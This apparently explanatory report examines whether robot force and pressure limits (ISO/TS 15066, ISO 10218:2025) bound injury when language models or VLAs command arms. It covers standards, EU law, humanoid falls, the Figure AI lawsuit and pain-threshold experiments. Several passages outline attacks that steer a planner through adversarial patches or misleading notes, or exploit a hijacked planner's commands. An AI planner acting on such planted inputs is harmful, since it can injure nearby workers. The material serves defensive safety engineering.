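# Power and force limits for collaborative robots as a bound on injury when a language model gives the commands

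## Power and force limiting, and robots commanded by language models

Power and force limiting (PFL) is a way to protect people who share a space with an industrial robot. The robot may touch them while moving, as long as the force and pressure of the contact stay below set limits. Engineers developed the method for robot arms that repeat a program somebody wrote and checked beforehand. Some arms now take commands from a language model, so nobody checks their motions beforehand.

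Suppose a technician assembling small housings asks a robot arm on the workbench for the housing on the left. A language model receives the request and a camera image, then chooses a motion that carries the gripper across the corner of the bench where the technician is steadying a fixture with one hand. The model may have confused left and right, or a sleeve may have hidden the hand from the camera, but in either case the gripper is about to hit the hand. The severity of any injury depends on the speed of the arm, the mass behind the gripper, the shape of the edge that hits first, and whether the hand has room to move back.

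Fences traditionally keep people away from robots, according to ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), known as ISO/TS 15066, but they also prevent the automation of many jobs that need a human hand partway through. The specification offers four ways to let people in, which *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space. In hand guiding, the person leads the arm by hand. Under speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the person, and the robot slows or stops before the two can meet. Power and force limiting (PFL) is for a moving robot that may hit someone who did not expect it. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, count PFL as the only one of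 the four that accounts for physical contact, presumably because a person who guides an arm by hand has chosen to touch it.

Distance monitoring works only while the sensors detect the person. PFL in its basic form works without information about where people are, which makes it an attractive backstop when a language model has overlooked a hand, but it makes the robot slower. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, expect distance monitoring or plain separation to remain the better choice for many applications that have to run fast. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) mentions research controllers that switch between PFL and distance monitoring depending on how far away the person is.

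### Contact, force, pain and injury

Contact between people and robots is regulated because nobody can rule out a collision when they work together as intended, according to the German accident insurers' association (DGUV). DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* therefore aims to keep the strain on the person low and tolerable.

In a transient contact, the impact is short and the body part can recoil. In a quasi-static contact, the body part is trapped between the robot and a bench, a wall or another part of the machine. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots likens the quasi-static case to clamping and the transient case to "a bump or knock". One collision can include both. When the gripper strikes a hand, the speed and the masses determine the force for an instant. Then,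 as Zanella and colleagues describe it, the arm either pushes the hand along or crushes it against whatever is behind it. Tissue tolerates more force in a short blow than in a sustained squeeze, and the specification allows at least twice the quasi-static value for contacts shorter than half a second.

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper named after the specification it criticises, found that the specification contains two sets of definitions for quasi-static and transient contact. One considers only whether the body part can recoil, while the other also considers how long the contact lasts. Suppose the technician's hand lies flat on the bench, and the arm strikes it, detects the collision and springs back at once. The hand could not recoil, so by the recoil test the contact is quasi-static and the lower limit applies. But guidance from the testing company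 TÜV Austria, which Kirschner and colleagues quote, treats a contact of up to half a second as transient if the person can withdraw afterwards, so the higher limit would apply. The recoil test is stricter, and Kirschner and colleagues think it slows the robot more than necessary. With a planner in charge, this ambiguity matters in practice because the planner's choice of path helps determine whether there is a bench behind the hand.

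Force, measured in newtons, is the total push, and pressure is that force divided by the area it acts on. A force of 60 newtons produces a pressure of 15 newtons per square centimetre through a flat pad of 4 square centimetres, but 240 newtons per square centimetre through a corner of 0.25 square centimetres. A contact can therefore stay within a force limit and still exceed a pressure limit. Zanella and colleagues point out that the area depends on the robot's shape, what it is holding and how it is oriented at the moment of contact.

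A biomechanical limit is the highest force or pressure allowed on a given part of the body. It could be based on either of two thresholds. Pain onset is the load at which a feeling of pressure first becomes painful. Injury onset is the load at which the first slight injury appears, which DGUV defines as swelling or a minor bruise. The published pressure limits are based on experiments with volunteers, and Universal Robots' *Tabellen zu Sicherheitsfunktionen*, a set of tables in the user manual for its arms, stresses that these experiments measured the onset of pain, not injury. A contact slightly above the limit should therefore cause pain before injury, at least for people like the volunteers and for the blunt surfaces assumed in the limits.

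### From the model to the motors

Between a spoken request and a moving arm lie several layers, and they differ greatly in how far anyone can vouch for them.

The language-driven planner, or planner for short, is at the top. It is the model that chooses the robot's motions, either a language model or a model that also takes images and outputs actions. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, distinguish two arrangements. A language model can select among skills the robot already has, such as "pick up" or "hand over", or a vision-language-action model (VLA) can output the robot's actions itself.

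Next, the motion controller turns the chosen action into joint commands and corrects them using feedback from the joints. It is designed to follow the request accurately and does so even when the request is bad.

The safety functions sit below the language model. They are the parts of the control system that monitor or limit the robot and whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Engineers build them to a stated reliability, graded as a performance level from a to e, with e the highest. The functions compare quantities such as the arm's speed and force with fixed limits. KANBrief (2010), from the German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, already described a safe control system as one that monitors every movement and stops the robot immediately if its speed or force is excessive. In Universal Robots' arms, exceeding any one limit triggers a protective stop.

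At the bottom are the motors, with their brakes. They move the arm when the layers above let them.

The standards rely on safety functions, regardless of how intelligent or considerate the layer giving the commands may be. In 2016 ISO called the integrity of the safety-related control system "of major importance" wherever people and robots share a workspace, particularly where that system controls speed and force. The current standard, ISO 10218-2:2025 (*Robotics — Safety requirements*), allows the safety functions for a collaborative application to be built into the robot, provided by a separate protective device, or split between the two.

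Early PFL methods estimated the external force from the motor currents and stopped the arm once they detected a contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* notes that this mostly reduces the force in the quasi-static phase. The initial impact occurs before the arm can detect it, and only a lower speed beforehand would reduce its force. The limit on transient contact therefore has to act as a speed limit before contact.

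Robotics researchers have built similar stacks around learned planners. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) describes a typical design in which the planner picks from certified skills, the skills expose settings that matter for safety, and low-level enforcers keep forces and rates of motion within bounds. Such an enforcer counts as a safety function under the standards only if it has been built and verified to a stated reliability, so ordinary control code does not qualify, even if it works very well in the laboratory. *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, from the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, reports the same problem with a path planner that learned by trial and error. The training method could not guarantee the planner's output, so the engineers designed a safety envelope around it.

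Developers of planners also distinguish a model's safety behaviour from limits on contact force. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that its Gemini robotics models can detect people entering their operating area and are meant to stop work, and adds that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Such behaviour can make collisions rarer, but it does not limit the force of those that still happen. For that, Google DeepMind (2025) points to low-level controllers that limit contact forces, which its model can work with and which are specific to each robot body. The models themselves are becoming easier to adapt to new bodies. Google DeepMind (2026) reports adapting a newer one to unfamiliar two-armed robots in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. The force limits do not transfer with the model, so someone has to set them again for every arm and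 tool.

### What a task program fixes and a planner leaves open

Under the 2025 ISO standard, the whole robot application must be made safe. This includes the robot and its tool, the workpieces, the supporting machinery and the task program, which is the set of instructions that define what the robot does in that application. ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because, in its view, only an application can be collaborative. The integrator, the company that puts the application together, can study a conventional task program line by line, and the program determines most of what matters in a collision.

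With a fixed program, the arm follows the same path in every cycle, so the integrator can walk round the bench and check where the arm could trap a finger against a surface and whether it ever rises to face height. A planner may approach the same housing from above in one cycle and sweep in low over the bench in the next. It may also bend the arm differently, which changes the effective mass, the mass that the arm presents at the point and in the direction of contact.

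The tool and workpiece matter just as much. A program for placing housings picks up only housings. ISO contrasts a small but harmful load (a hot metal bolt) with a large but harmless one (a box of paper tissues) to show how much risk can vary within one kind of application. A planner given the command "clear the bench" could pick up both within a minute, and if the arm can change its own gripper, the tool can vary too.

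Speed is usually the easiest of these to recover. The program sets the speed at each point, with lower speeds near people. A planner may request any speed, but a safety function can cap it.

How much an integrator can check in advance depends on the interface. If a language model can only call ten tested skills, each with a fixed tool and a fixed approach, the integrator can check nearly as much as with an ordinary program, but very little if a VLA outputs motions directly. The standard covers intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and nobody can say with much confidence where foreseeable misuse ends for a machine that accepts any sentence as an instruction.

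### Errors, attacks and the claim

Harmful commands can be erratic or adversarial. An erratic command comes from an error, without anyone intending harm. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives the typical causes: the model misreads an instruction, hallucinates an object or generates an unexpected motion, and the arm enters a worker's space. An adversarial command is one that somebody chose, or induced the planner to choose, to hurt a person. *ANNIE* (2025) reviews earlier attacks of this sort, including Wang's use of adversarial patches to manipulate the inputs of the model OpenVLA and Chen's attacks that drove learned controllers off their trajectories. Most of that work measured whether the robot's output changed. *ANNIE* instead takes its definition of safety from ISO/TS 15066, so the goal of an attack is to create a physical hazard, not just to make the task fail.

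A safety function measures speed or force, so it responds the same way to an arm moving at half a metre per second whether a model's error or an attacker caused the motion. The attacker is more dangerous to the person at the bench. Erratic commands move the arm more or less at random, and most will miss the person. An attacker can look for the most harmful combination, such as using the sharpest object within reach to strike a hand resting on the bench, and repeating the blow after each restart. An attacker may find a gap in the protection in an afternoon, when errors would expose it only once in many years.

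PFL can bound injury from a robot commanded by a language model only if a limit enforced below the planner holds whatever the planner commands. If this is true, nobody needs to predict the planner. The integrator works out the worst reachable contact, meaning the most harmful contact possible within the limits that the safety functions enforce, and if that contact is tolerable, so is any other the planner might cause. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* relies on this reasoning when it concludes that VLAs must not run as unconstrained controllers and need certified safety mechanisms around them. The reasoning is strongest for speed, which the arm can measure directly, and weaker for pressure, because the arm cannot directly measure the area of whatever edge touches the skin.

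The limit itself may be too high for someone more fragile than the volunteers, or for a body part that the original program would never have reached. The standards cover workplaces where only working adults have access. ISO wrote in 2016 that it expected the values to change in future editions.

A sound limit may also go unenforced. Someone has to enter the right settings for the arm, tool and load in use, and make sure that neither the planner nor anyone who has taken it over can change them. Hartmann and colleagues warn that an intruder who gets into a networked robot could switch off its safety functions. The limits would then give no protection, however well they were chosen.

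Finally, the robot may cause a kind of injury that the limits do not measure. The specification deals with blunt contact and, as Kirschner and colleagues note, designers following it should avoid sharp contact altogether. When Nelson Shea introduced the specification, she raised the case of a force-limited robot whose job is to handle a knife. A planner can create the same hazard by having a robot pick up a knife, and the arm's speed and motor forces may stay within their limits throughout.

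## Which standards apply and what they require

Anyone who installs a robot arm to work beside people in a factory will normally follow ISO 10218, a two-part standard. Part 1 covers the robot as the manufacturer sells it, which ISO calls "partly completed machinery" because the arm has no job until someone adds a tool and a program. Part 2 covers the finished application and holds most of the rules on contact with people. Its duties fall on whoever does the integration. Nelson Shea (2025) warns in *Warning! Explicit Content* that many end users assemble their own equipment and may wrongly think that Part 2 does not apply to them.

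### From 2011 to 2025

ISO first published Part 1 of ISO 10218 in 2006, then revised it in 2011 and added Part 2. The 2011 text listed four ways of letting people share a robot's space, including power and force limiting (PFL). Hartmann and colleagues compared the editions clause by clause and found no technical detail in the 2011 text on how to carry them out. An integrator could therefore allow contact without an agreed limit on how hard it could be. ISO/TS 15066 supplied numerical limits in 2016. It was a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still in development, and integrators had to read it alongside the standard.

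In February 2025 ISO published new editions of both parts. ISO says Part 2 now contains most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues go further, writing at one point that the standard has "fully absorbed" the specification. In mid-2026 ISO's catalogue entry for Part 2 (ISO, 2025) still listed the specification as a complementary document, and Nelson Shea expects it to become a standard of its own "in due course".

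In May 2025, Nelson Shea expected the United States and Canada to adopt the 2025 edition later that year, as ANSI R15.06 and CSA Z434, and ISO to withdraw the 2011 edition around spring 2027. Until then, buyers may find robots built to either edition. The difference matters for a robot controlled by a language-driven planner because the 2011 edition of Part 1 required only a few safety functions, while the 2025 edition requires more than twenty.

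### Binding duties and advisory numbers

The parts of ISO 10218-2:2025 that matter most for contact with people are spread over several clauses and annexes.

| Subject | Place in the standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment for contact between moving parts and people | 4.3.2 | Normative |
| Cybersecurity | 5.2.16 | Normative |
| Configuring the safety functions | 5.5.5 | Normative |
| Power and force limiting | 5.14.6 | Normative |
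| Checking the biomechanical limits | 6.3.3 | Normative |
| Required performance levels | Annex C | Normative |
| Separation distance for distance monitoring | Annex L | Normative |
| Force and pressure limits | Annex M | Informative |
| Validation of PFL applications | Annex N | Informative |

An integrator who uses PFL starts with clause 4.3.2 and works out which contacts can happen, whether each is transient or quasi-static, and how much force and pressure it would exert. Clause 5.14.6 then requires measures to make those contacts milder, such as rounder edges, larger contact surfaces and softer materials. It also calls for a separate assessment of contact with the face and head, which ISO/TS 15066 stressed less. Clause 6.3.3 requires the integrator to measure the forces and pressures. The instruction handbook must give the user the biomechanical limits, the contact areas and the effective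 masses.

To claim that its application conforms to the standard, a company must meet every normative clause that applies. Informative annexes offer guidance that the company may depart from. Neither the clauses nor the annexes have the force of law on their own. To conform, the integrator must therefore limit contact and measure it, but does not have to use the values that Annex M gives for 29 regions of the body. A plant could choose lower values for a worker who bruises easily, or argue for higher ones based on newer experiments.

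In practice, few integrators will want to defend their own contact limits to an inspector, so the annex's values serve as the default. Hartmann and colleagues call the annex an essential reference for configuring safety functions. Yet ISO made the formula for separation distance binding and left the contact limits advisory. One plausible reason is that braking distances and walking speeds are easier to agree on than the point at which contact becomes painful.

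A buyer therefore cannot learn from a certificate of conformity alone how hard a robot may hit someone, and has to ask which limits the integrator used. If a planner commands the arm, the handbook's figures for contact area and effective mass are credible only if they are for the worst contact the arm could make.

### When a planner writes the task program

The 2011 edition of Part 2 defined a collaborative robot as a type of machine. The 2025 edition uses the word "collaborative" only for applications, so a manufacturer who builds force limiting into an arm cannot certify the arm as safe to touch until someone has chosen a tool and a task.

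The standard also treats a task program as something that exists before production begins. For example, in one operating mode an integrator may run the arm at high speed, but only to check a program and only while holding a three-position switch that stops the arm if their hand relaxes or clenches. If a planner composes its motions during the shift, there is no program to check in that mode. None of the clause headings in Part 2 deals with programs that a robot's controller generates as it works.

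Under a strict reading of the standard, each new motion would count as a change to the application. The integrator would have to assess and verify it before the arm moved, which would defeat the purpose of a robot that takes spoken requests. A more workable reading treats the planner and everything it can command as the task program. If the planner only selects from tested skills, the integrator also has to assess the possible sequences of those skills. For a VLA, which outputs motions directly, the assessment has to be based on the worst contact the robot could make.

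The standard allows for this. Clause 4.3.2 concerns contacts that may occur between people and moving parts, whatever command leads to them. As Hartmann and colleagues describe it, Annex N already has the integrator measure worst-case situations, so the method does not require measuring every cycle of a program.

For the general method of risk assessment, ISO 10218 refers to ISO 12100, which defines risk as a combination of how severe a harm would be and how likely it is. An integrator can estimate how often a hand will be in the arm's path when the robot runs a fixed program, but has no comparable basis for estimating how often a planner will misread a request. Even a rate measured in tests may no longer apply after the supplier updates the model. The cautious course is to assume that contact will happen and judge it on severity alone.

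That choice also determines how the integrator must handle model updates. If the assessment relied on the planner's behaviour, such as a tendency to keep the robot away from faces, every update changes the application and the integrator must repeat the assessment. Updating the model changes little if the assessment relied only on limits that the safety functions enforce and those limits stay the same.

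### Class I and Class II robots

Part 1 of the 2025 edition classifies robots by physical capability. A Class I robot has a manipulator (the moving arm) with a mass of no more than 10 kilograms, exerts no more than 50 newtons, and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. A robot that exceeds these limits belongs to Class II. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists a test for the maximum force of Class I robots among the main changes, so a manufacturer has to show that the arm stays within 50 newtons.

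| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulator mass | Up to 10 kg | Any robot above one or more of the Class I thresholds |
| Maximum force | Up to 50 N | |
| Speed | Up to 250 mm/s | |
| Required reliability of safety functions | PL b or SIL 1 | PL d or SIL 2 |

ISO 13849-1 defines performance levels (PL) for the reliability of safety functions. A safety function at PL d must have less than a one in a million chance per hour of failing dangerously, and one at PL b must have less than a one in 100,000 chance. For a robot that runs day and night, these limits correspond to one dangerous failure in about 114 years and one in about 11 years. The safety integrity level (SIL) is a parallel scale for the same kind of reliability.

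The lower grade for Class I makes sense because such an arm can do little damage even when a safety function fails. If all 10 kilograms moved at the full 250 millimetres per second, the kinetic energy would be ½ × 10 × 0.25², or about 0.3 joules, the same as a 100-gram apple that has fallen 32 centimetres. A planner cannot make the arm exceed what its hardware can deliver, so Class I comes closer than anything else in the standard to a limit that holds for every command.

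Class I does not cover the tool, though. Fifty newtons through a corner of 0.25 square centimetres produce 200 newtons per square centimetre, and a small blade needs far less than that to cut. Arms sold for work beside people commonly move faster than 250 millimetres per second, which puts them in Class II, where protection depends on safety functions at PL d.

The performance level rates only the safety function, so planner errors do not lower it, but they do make safety depend more on that function. If an arm's speed limit fails unnoticed, a fixed program that never commands more than the permitted speed will run harmlessly until the next inspection. A planner that occasionally commands twice that speed can cause a hard blow before then, perhaps on the same day.

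### Cybersecurity

The 2011 edition had no rules on cybersecurity. In 2025 ISO added them to both parts, covering attacks that could affect safety. The robot manufacturer must assess cyber threats and, if it finds a relevant risk, secure the communication interfaces, authenticate users and encrypt the protocols. Under clause 5.2.16, the integrator must assess threats to the whole application and take measures against unauthorised access to the controls. The handbook must describe the existing protection, such as firewalls and recovery plans, and what the user has to keep doing, such as installing updates. Clause 5.5.5 requires checksums and protection against unauthorised changes to the safety function settings.

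These measures work better against an intruder who breaks into the network and reprograms the arm than against an attack on a planner, which may need no unauthorised access. Someone can stick a printed pattern on a box, or leave a note with misleading instructions on the bench, and the planner takes it in through its normal camera. Authentication and encryption don't stop this, even when they work correctly. A thorough threat assessment would include the attack, but the remedy has to come from elsewhere, mainly from safety functions that the planner cannot change.

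### European law

Nelson Shea writes that Europe adopts the standard automatically once ISO publishes it, but adoption alone brings no legal advantage. The advantage comes when the European Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows a cited, or "harmonised", standard may presume that the machine meets the requirements of machinery law that the standard covers. ISO writes that it kept Part 2 aligned with the minimum requirements for a harmonised standard. An integrator who wants to rely on the presumption should check that the edition they are using is cited under the law that applies on the day the machine goes on the market.

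The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-related software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption. If a system with self-evolving behaviour uses machine learning to perform a safety function, the manufacturer must have an outside body assess it. A planner that only proposes motions, with a conventional safety function beneath it, does not perform a safety function itself. It would perform one if the manufacturer relied on it to detect people and slow the arm down, and could then require outside assessment.

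The regulation also requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This rule applies more directly to a robot with a language-driven planner than anything in the cybersecurity clause of ISO 10218, because it covers changes made by the planner as well as by an intruder.

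### Workplaces inside the scope and places outside it

ISO 10218 applies to industrial environments, which ISO defines as workplaces where the public has restricted access or is not reasonably expected to be present. These include warehouses, logistics centres and laboratories as well as factories, and ISO states that laboratory automation is not a medical use. The people in these places are working adults, whom an employer can train and equip.

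The standard excludes robots in consumer products and household use, service robots that the public can approach, medical and healthcare robots, and aids for people with physical impairments. It also excludes military, law enforcement, underwater and space robots, and machines that lift or carry people. An arm and planner that the standard covers at an assembly bench can therefore fall outside its scope in a kitchen, a hotel lobby or a hospital ward. ISO has separate standards for some of these cases, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots.

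Even on a factory floor, the standard does not cover dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid, the processing of materials, or explosive atmospheres. An integrator can keep a fixed program away from acid, but a planner told to tidy a laboratory bench may well pick up a bottle of it. Before relying on the standard, the integrator would have to remove such objects from the arm's reach or address the hazard in another way.

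An arm on a mobile platform counts as an industrial robot, and the standard's rules for arms still apply to it. But the standard doesn't cover hazards from the platform's own movement, so an integrator needs another standard for the risk that the robot drives into someone.

ANSI notes that engineers can use the safety principles of ISO 10218 for robots outside its scope. Reducing speed, rounding edges, measuring contact, and keeping safety functions separate from the task program all apply fairly well to household robots. The limits that ISO intended for working adults apply less well, because households include toddlers at the height of a robot's gripper and older people whose skin tears easily.

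### Robots that have to balance

For an arm bolted to a bench, stopping is nearly always the safe response. The controller cuts the power and the brakes hold the joints in place, although the arm may still be clamping someone's hand. Every limit in PFL depends on a safe stop, because a safety function that detects excessive speed or force must be able to respond without causing harm.

A humanoid robot on two legs has no such resting state. It stands because its motors keep making small corrections, and without power it topples or folds up. A rough model of the falling robot is a rigid, uniform post, 1.7 metres tall and with a mass of 60 kilograms, that tips over about its feet. The centre of mass drops by 0.85 metres, which releases 60 × 9.81 × 0.85, or about 500 joules. The top of the post reaches the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 metres per second. A real robot would bend at the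 knees and hit somewhat differently, but the energy is some 1,600 times that of the Class I arm at full speed.

Limits on motor force cannot cap the impact of a falling robot, because gravity drives the fall. Designers can have the robot kneel before it cuts the power, or stop the arms and keep the legs running. Both options make the emergency stop depend on the balance controller when something in the robot has already gone wrong. An attacker who has taken over the planner could also command an excessive speed beside a seated worker, so that the protective stop makes the robot fall on the worker.

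ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that stay upright through active control, whether on legs or wheels. It was still being drafted in 2025. ISO 10218 is not a substitute because it does not cover the hazards of a robot's own locomotion.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

One lawsuit involves someone applying a pain threshold to a robot of this kind. Figure AI builds humanoid robots and has shown one that appears to act on open-ended spoken requests. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed a complaint on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He alleges that the company dismissed him for raising safety concerns.

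According to the complaint quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Gruendel ran impact tests in July 2025 to measure how hard the robot could hit. It moved at "super-human speed" and produced a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", which he calculated was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also describes a robot that malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator next to an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. Gruendel says that he pressed for an emergency stop button and that the company cooperated at first, then more or less dropped the work.

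A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". According to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a note on the case by the law firm DDG, the complaint alleges that the company cited a "change in direction" on 2 September 2025. These reports, from November and December 2025, mention no ruling, so the test results are one side's allegations.

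Even a judgment might not settle how dangerous the robot was. Gruendel is suing over retaliation and wrongful termination, and one of the California laws he relies on protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. A court could decide whether his belief was reasonable without establishing how much force the robot's fist delivered.

It is also uncertain which pain threshold Gruendel used, because the press accounts do not specify it. Pascal, in *The complaint alleges that Gruendel was recruited to lead Figure's product-safety program*, identifies it as the one in ISO 15066, but this is weak support because ChatGPT wrote that summary. If Pascal is right, Gruendel applied a limit meant for adults working beside an industrial robot to a humanoid that its maker was considering for homes. Gizmodo reports that the chief executive had asked him early in 2025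 what it would take to put the robots in homes.

It is fair to use the limit as a warning in this way. A robot that can exceed the pain threshold of healthy adults by a factor of twenty should not swing its arms freely near a child, and that is clear even without a household standard. The warning matters for workplaces too, because the same model had by then worked on a BMW assembly line for eleven months, according to Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs That New Robot Could*.

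However, the factor of twenty does not measure the injury, because scaling up a pain limit does not predict when bones break. Gruendel needed a separate estimate for skull fracture. If that estimate and the pain threshold he used refer to the same blow, the skull would fracture at less than ten times the threshold.

The comparison is even weaker as evidence of safety. A punch below the limit would have been reassuring about blunt blows to working adults, but it would not have shown what happens if the robot loses its balance while a toddler is standing behind it.

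## How the pain and injury limits were obtained

The limits for a robot clamping a worker's abdomen are 110 newtons of force and 140 newtons per square centimetre of pressure. The pressure limit is based on the pressure at which volunteers first felt pain, whereas the force limit comes from older publications about slight injuries. Both limits appear in the annex of DGUV's information sheet *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) and in ISO/TS 15066.

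The table gives the annex's limits for seven regions of the body. Clamping stands for quasi-static contact and impact for transient contact.

| Body region | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Clamping force (N) | Impact pressure (N/cm²) | Impact force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | none given | none given |
| Face | 110 | 65 | none given | none given |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 240–340 | 280 |
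| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 280 | 220 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 190–220 | 150 | 380–440 | 300 |
| Hand and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 380–600 | 280 |
| Thigh and knee | 220–250 | 220 | 440–500 | 440 |

The annex gives one force limit for each body region but a pressure limit for each of 29 points, so some regions have a range of pressure limits. The impact limits are twice the clamping limits. Integrators working to ISO 10218-2:2025 should take the values from Annex M of that standard.

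*Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), a report by the research institute Fraunhofer IFF for DGUV, explains how the two kinds of limit fit together. For a small contact area, the highest permissible force is the pressure limit multiplied by the area. This force increases with the area until it reaches the force limit, then stays there. For the abdomen, it reaches the force limit at 110 N ÷ 140 N/cm², or about 0.8 cm², the area of a square with sides of about 9 mm. Real contacts do not spread the load evenly, so an integrator has to check both limits.

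### Pressure limits from the Mainz experiment

The medical faculty of the University of Mainz measured the pressures. It tested 100 people three times at each of the 29 points, according to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015). Melia and colleagues' paper on the experiment, *Pressure pain thresholds* (2017), adds that all 100 were healthy, 57 were men, and their ages ranged from 18 to 66.

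The researchers used an algometer, a machine that pushes a plunger against the body and records the load. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes a plunger with a square face of 14 by 14 millimetres and strongly rounded edges. Vacuum mattresses kept the volunteer still while the force rose by 2 to 5 newtons per second. The volunteer pressed a button when the pressure became painful. Sensors recorded the force, how far the plunger sank in, and the distribution of pressure across its face, so the researchers could use the highest local pressure rather than the average. They obtained about 9,000 usable measurements.

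At that rate, the force takes 12 to 30 seconds to reach 60 newtons. The volunteers expected the load, felt it grow and could stop it at any time by pressing a button. Being slowly clamped by a robot might feel similar, except that the worker has no such button. A blow from a moving gripper lasts a fraction of a second, and the Mainz experiment contains no data on blows.

### Most people feel pain at the limit

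Each pressure limit is the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds measured in Mainz, so three quarters of the thresholds lie at or below it. Suppose eight volunteers first feel pain at 80, 100, 120, 140, 160, 180, 220 and 260 newtons per square centimetre. The 75th percentile is 180, and a robot that presses at exactly that limit hurts six of the eight.

A limit at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds spares only 25% of people from pain when contact reaches the limit. To spare 75%, the limit would have to be at the 25th percentile, which is 100 in the example. The two percentiles are also far apart in real data. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) reports a 25th percentile of 151 newtons per square centimetre and a 75th percentile of 234 for the back of the hand in 90 Korean men.

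Most people would therefore feel pain from contact at a pressure limit chosen in this way, but if the assumption behind the limits is right, they would not be injured.

### Force limits and the factor of two

The force limits are based on 180 publications that DGUV's research institute evaluated to find the force at which the slightest injuries begin, those below level 1 (minor injury) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The pressure and force limits in the same row of the table therefore use different criteria, the onset of pain for pressure and slight injury for force. DGUV considered the force limits "sufficiently conservative" but announced further research on them.

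The factor of two for impacts also comes from the literature. DGUV cites Yamada and colleagues, who studied pain tolerance in 1997, and Mewes and Mauser, who studied crushing points on machines. DGUV reads this work as supporting a factor of at least two and usually more, so it chose two, the lowest value, and applied it everywhere except the head and face.

In *From Head to Toe*, a talk on Fraunhofer IFF's experiments, Behrens and Elkmann (2019) report that the institute searched more than 800 sources for impact studies that had ethical approval, used living volunteers and caused nothing worse than a bruise. It found only a few, mostly about how the body moves when struck, and concluded that limits for impacts needed new experiments.

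### The Fraunhofer experiments

*A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske, Umbreit and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest set of such experiments. The accident insurers paid for them, and 112 volunteers took part in five groups. The researchers tested 28 of the 29 points and collected about 29,000 observations.

For clamping, they used the same type of algometer used in Mainz, driven by a hand crank at about a millimetre per second. For impacts, they built a pendulum with an adjustable mass of 1.9 to 20 kilograms and a top speed of 1.25 metres per second. Each machine could carry either an aluminium copy of the Mainz plunger, which they call semi-sharp, or a blunt foam disc 30 millimetres across.

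Straps and vacuum cushions held the body part in place. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones that played nature sounds, so they would not tense their muscles just before a blow. The experimenter released the pendulum from slightly higher each time, raising the speed in steps of 0.05 metres per second (0.01 for the head), until the volunteer said "stop". The pain threshold lay somewhere between the peak forces of the last painless blow and the first painful one, so the researchers recorded the midpoint.

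Behrens and Pliske used these data to test whether the duration and shape of a contact matter. At every point tested, it took more force to cause pain in an impact than in a slow clamp, and more with a blunt surface than with a semi-sharp one. These results support setting separate limits for each case.

Behrens and colleagues then fitted a curve to the thresholds at each point. It gives the share of a group that feels pain at a load y:

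share in pain = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ln y − β₀ − β₁x) ÷ α))

x is the proportion of men in the group, β₀ sets the typical threshold, β₁ sets the difference between the sexes, and α sets how widely thresholds vary between people. For a blunt clamp on the back of the hand, β₀ is 4.67, β₁ is 0 and α is 0.28. With these values, the formula gives about 73% of people who would feel pain at the ISO/TS 15066 limit of 140 newtons. That is close to the 75% on which the pressure limits are based, although this force limit came from publications about injuries.

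The force limits for the trunk are less protective. In a group with 70% men, by the same calculation, 95% would be in pain at the limit for the breastbone and 96% at the limit for the abdomen. Behrens and colleagues describe the specification's stated aim as preventing any stress beyond the onset of pain, which the trunk limits fail to do for nearly everyone.

### Differences between men and women

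Women tended to feel pain at lower loads than men, mainly on the trunk, arms and legs. Behrens and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the sexes in 45 of 96 combinations of body point, contact shape and type of load. Three of the 45 are for the chest muscle, where only men were tested, so they cannot reflect a difference between the sexes. By the researchers' criterion, sex made no difference on the head or at most points on the hand.

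The difference between women and men, where it exists, can be large. For a blunt clamp on the breastbone, the fitted curve puts the 75th percentile at about 50 newtons for women and just under 100 for men. A single limit for both is either strict for men or lax for women. Behrens and colleagues calculated their proposed limits for a workforce that is 70% men, roughly the share in European manufacturing. A plant that employs mostly women could use the same formula with its own share of men and get lower limits.

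The next table compares the values in ISO/TS 15066 with these proposals. In each cell, the specification's limit comes first and the proposed limit second.

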